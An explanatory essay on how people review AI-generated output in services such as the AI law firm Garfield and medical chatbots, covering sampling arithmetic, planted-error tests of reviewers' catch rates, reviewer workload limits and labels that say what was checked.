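Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses AI to help people recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening court action. The solicitors' regulator, the SRA, authorised it in 2025 on the understanding that claims would be overseen more closely during the launch phase. The system can't propose case law, which prevents invented citations. Clients must approve every step, and named solicitors are accountable for all its output.

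Philip Young, the founder of an AI-only law firm, began by checking all of its output. The Law Gazette noted that this would not be viable if the service became popular. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results.

Sampling doesn't seem to have replaced full review yet. Young was still reviewing all of the platform's output in August 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*. In April 2026 he said a lawyer still checked documents written with language models before they went out (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). Wooff's *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (2026) describes him as still reviewing AI-generated content in July. One person can probably manage this for now, because users had started only about 600 claims in just over a year, roughly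 a dozen a week.

Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change Garfield's work, and that human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right, but lawyers who had stopped reading carefully would also make few changes. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that Garfield won its first trial in 2026, a £7,000 claim for a freelance consultant. A judge and the other side's lawyers had read its documents, which is a better test than customer satisfaction, but one win can't show how often Garfield makes errors.

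Sampling is good at revealing that a system has a problem and poor at protecting the people who receive its advice. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful and a reviewer checks 100 at random. If the reviewer recognises every harmful answer, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

But the check protects only those 100 recipients. If the system produces 10,000 answers, about 200 are harmful, and the reviewer will stop two of them on average while the other 198 go out.

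The result also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who recognises only 34% of harmful answers has a 49% chance of finding at least one in the sample. Rarer errors require larger samples. If one answer in 1,000 is lethal, even a perfect reviewer would need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one lethal answer.

Reviewing the riskiest kinds of answers can protect more people than reviewing the same number at random. Suppose 1,000 of a firm's 10,000 answers are of a risky kind, such as replies to a counterclaim, and contain 110 of the 200 harmful ones. A perfect reviewer who checks those 1,000 stops 110 harmful answers, while one who checks 1,000 at random stops about 20. The reviewer should still check some of the answers classed as safe at random, or nobody will find out if the firm has misjudged which ones are risky.

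However the sample is chosen, its main value is that the firm can use the errors found in it to correct other letters. If a reviewer finds a wrong deadline in one letter and the firm fixes the template, everyone who gets a later letter benefits. The firm can also look for the same mistake in letters it has already sent.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A clinic could measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by mixing drafts with known errors into the ordinary queue. The software would stop these drafts from reaching patients, and the share that reviewers corrected would be the catch rate. The clinic could measure the spoil rate in the same way, using drafts known to be good.

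The published accounts of Mo, ASHABot, CataractBot and Garfield don't describe tests like this. Alan and Garfield both use simulated users, but to test the AI system, not the person who checks it. The closest evidence comes from experiments, such as the one with dog X-rays, where researchers knew or had agreed on the right answers. These experiments show that the method can measure how many errors reviewers catch, but the participants knew they were in a study.

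Planted errors have to be realistic. If they are all misspelt drug names, the clinic won't learn whether doctors notice a missing warning. They also have to be clear errors, because a surgeon who approves "ten days" for hair washing hasn't missed anything if half the hospital's surgeons would agree.

Estimating how often reviewers catch errors takes many cases. If reviewers catch 34 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 25% and 44%. If one doctor catches 3 of 10, the range is 7% to 65%, which is far too wide to judge that doctor. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. That would help while the planting continued, but the measured rate would overstate the share of errors reviewers catch once it stopped.

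Clinics can estimate a reviewer's catch rate without planting errors by having two people check the same answers separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the 15 errors that the second found, which suggests that the first catches about 67% of errors and that there are about 30 in total. The true catch rate is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

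### Limits on workload

None of these projects tested a limit on how many answers one person may review, but two of them show what happens when requests exceed the time or attention reviewers have. ASHABot sent nurse-midwives about four requests each a day, on top of a full-time job, and several of them worried about the extra work and being held accountable for their replies. At the eye hospital, experts left 25% of the logistical questions unverified but only 1% of the medical ones. Many of the logistical questions arrived the day before surgery, when anxious families asked the same thing repeatedly.

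Sachdeva and colleagues think incentives played a part too. A correction about one patient's appointment couldn't go into the chatbot's reference material, so it didn't reduce the coordinators' future work. Giving the chatbot access to the hospital's schedule might help more than reminding staff.

Suppose a doctor has an hour a day to review drafts and needs two minutes for each. The daily limit is then 30 drafts. If 50 arrive, the clinic can delay 20, send 20 without review, find another doctor, or let the doctor spend 72 seconds on each. Without a limit, the last option is the most likely, because nobody has to choose it and every message still goes out under the doctor's name. A limit makes the shortage of review time visible, though it doesn't make anyone read more carefully.

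### Labels that say what someone checked

CataractBot's labels show patients whether an expert has approved an answer yet. Mo's messages look different from a doctor's, and patients can see when a doctor has hidden one. These labels are more informative than a doctor's name under a message, but they don't show what the doctor checked. A more specific label might be "Dr Shah checked this dose against your current medicines." The patient would then know that the rest of the answer may be unchecked, and the doctor would have a definite task.

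Organisations may be reluctant to show recipients errors that a check finds. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with an adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of those an AI system helped correct the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. People who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, but seeing the AI correct it didn't make them trust the AI more.

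In that experiment an AI was checking a person, so the result may not hold when a person checks an AI. The experiment also measured trust, not errors caught. But if recipients respond to visible corrections in the same way, a clinic that reports what its reviewers fix could be trusted less than one that doesn't, even if its advice is safer.
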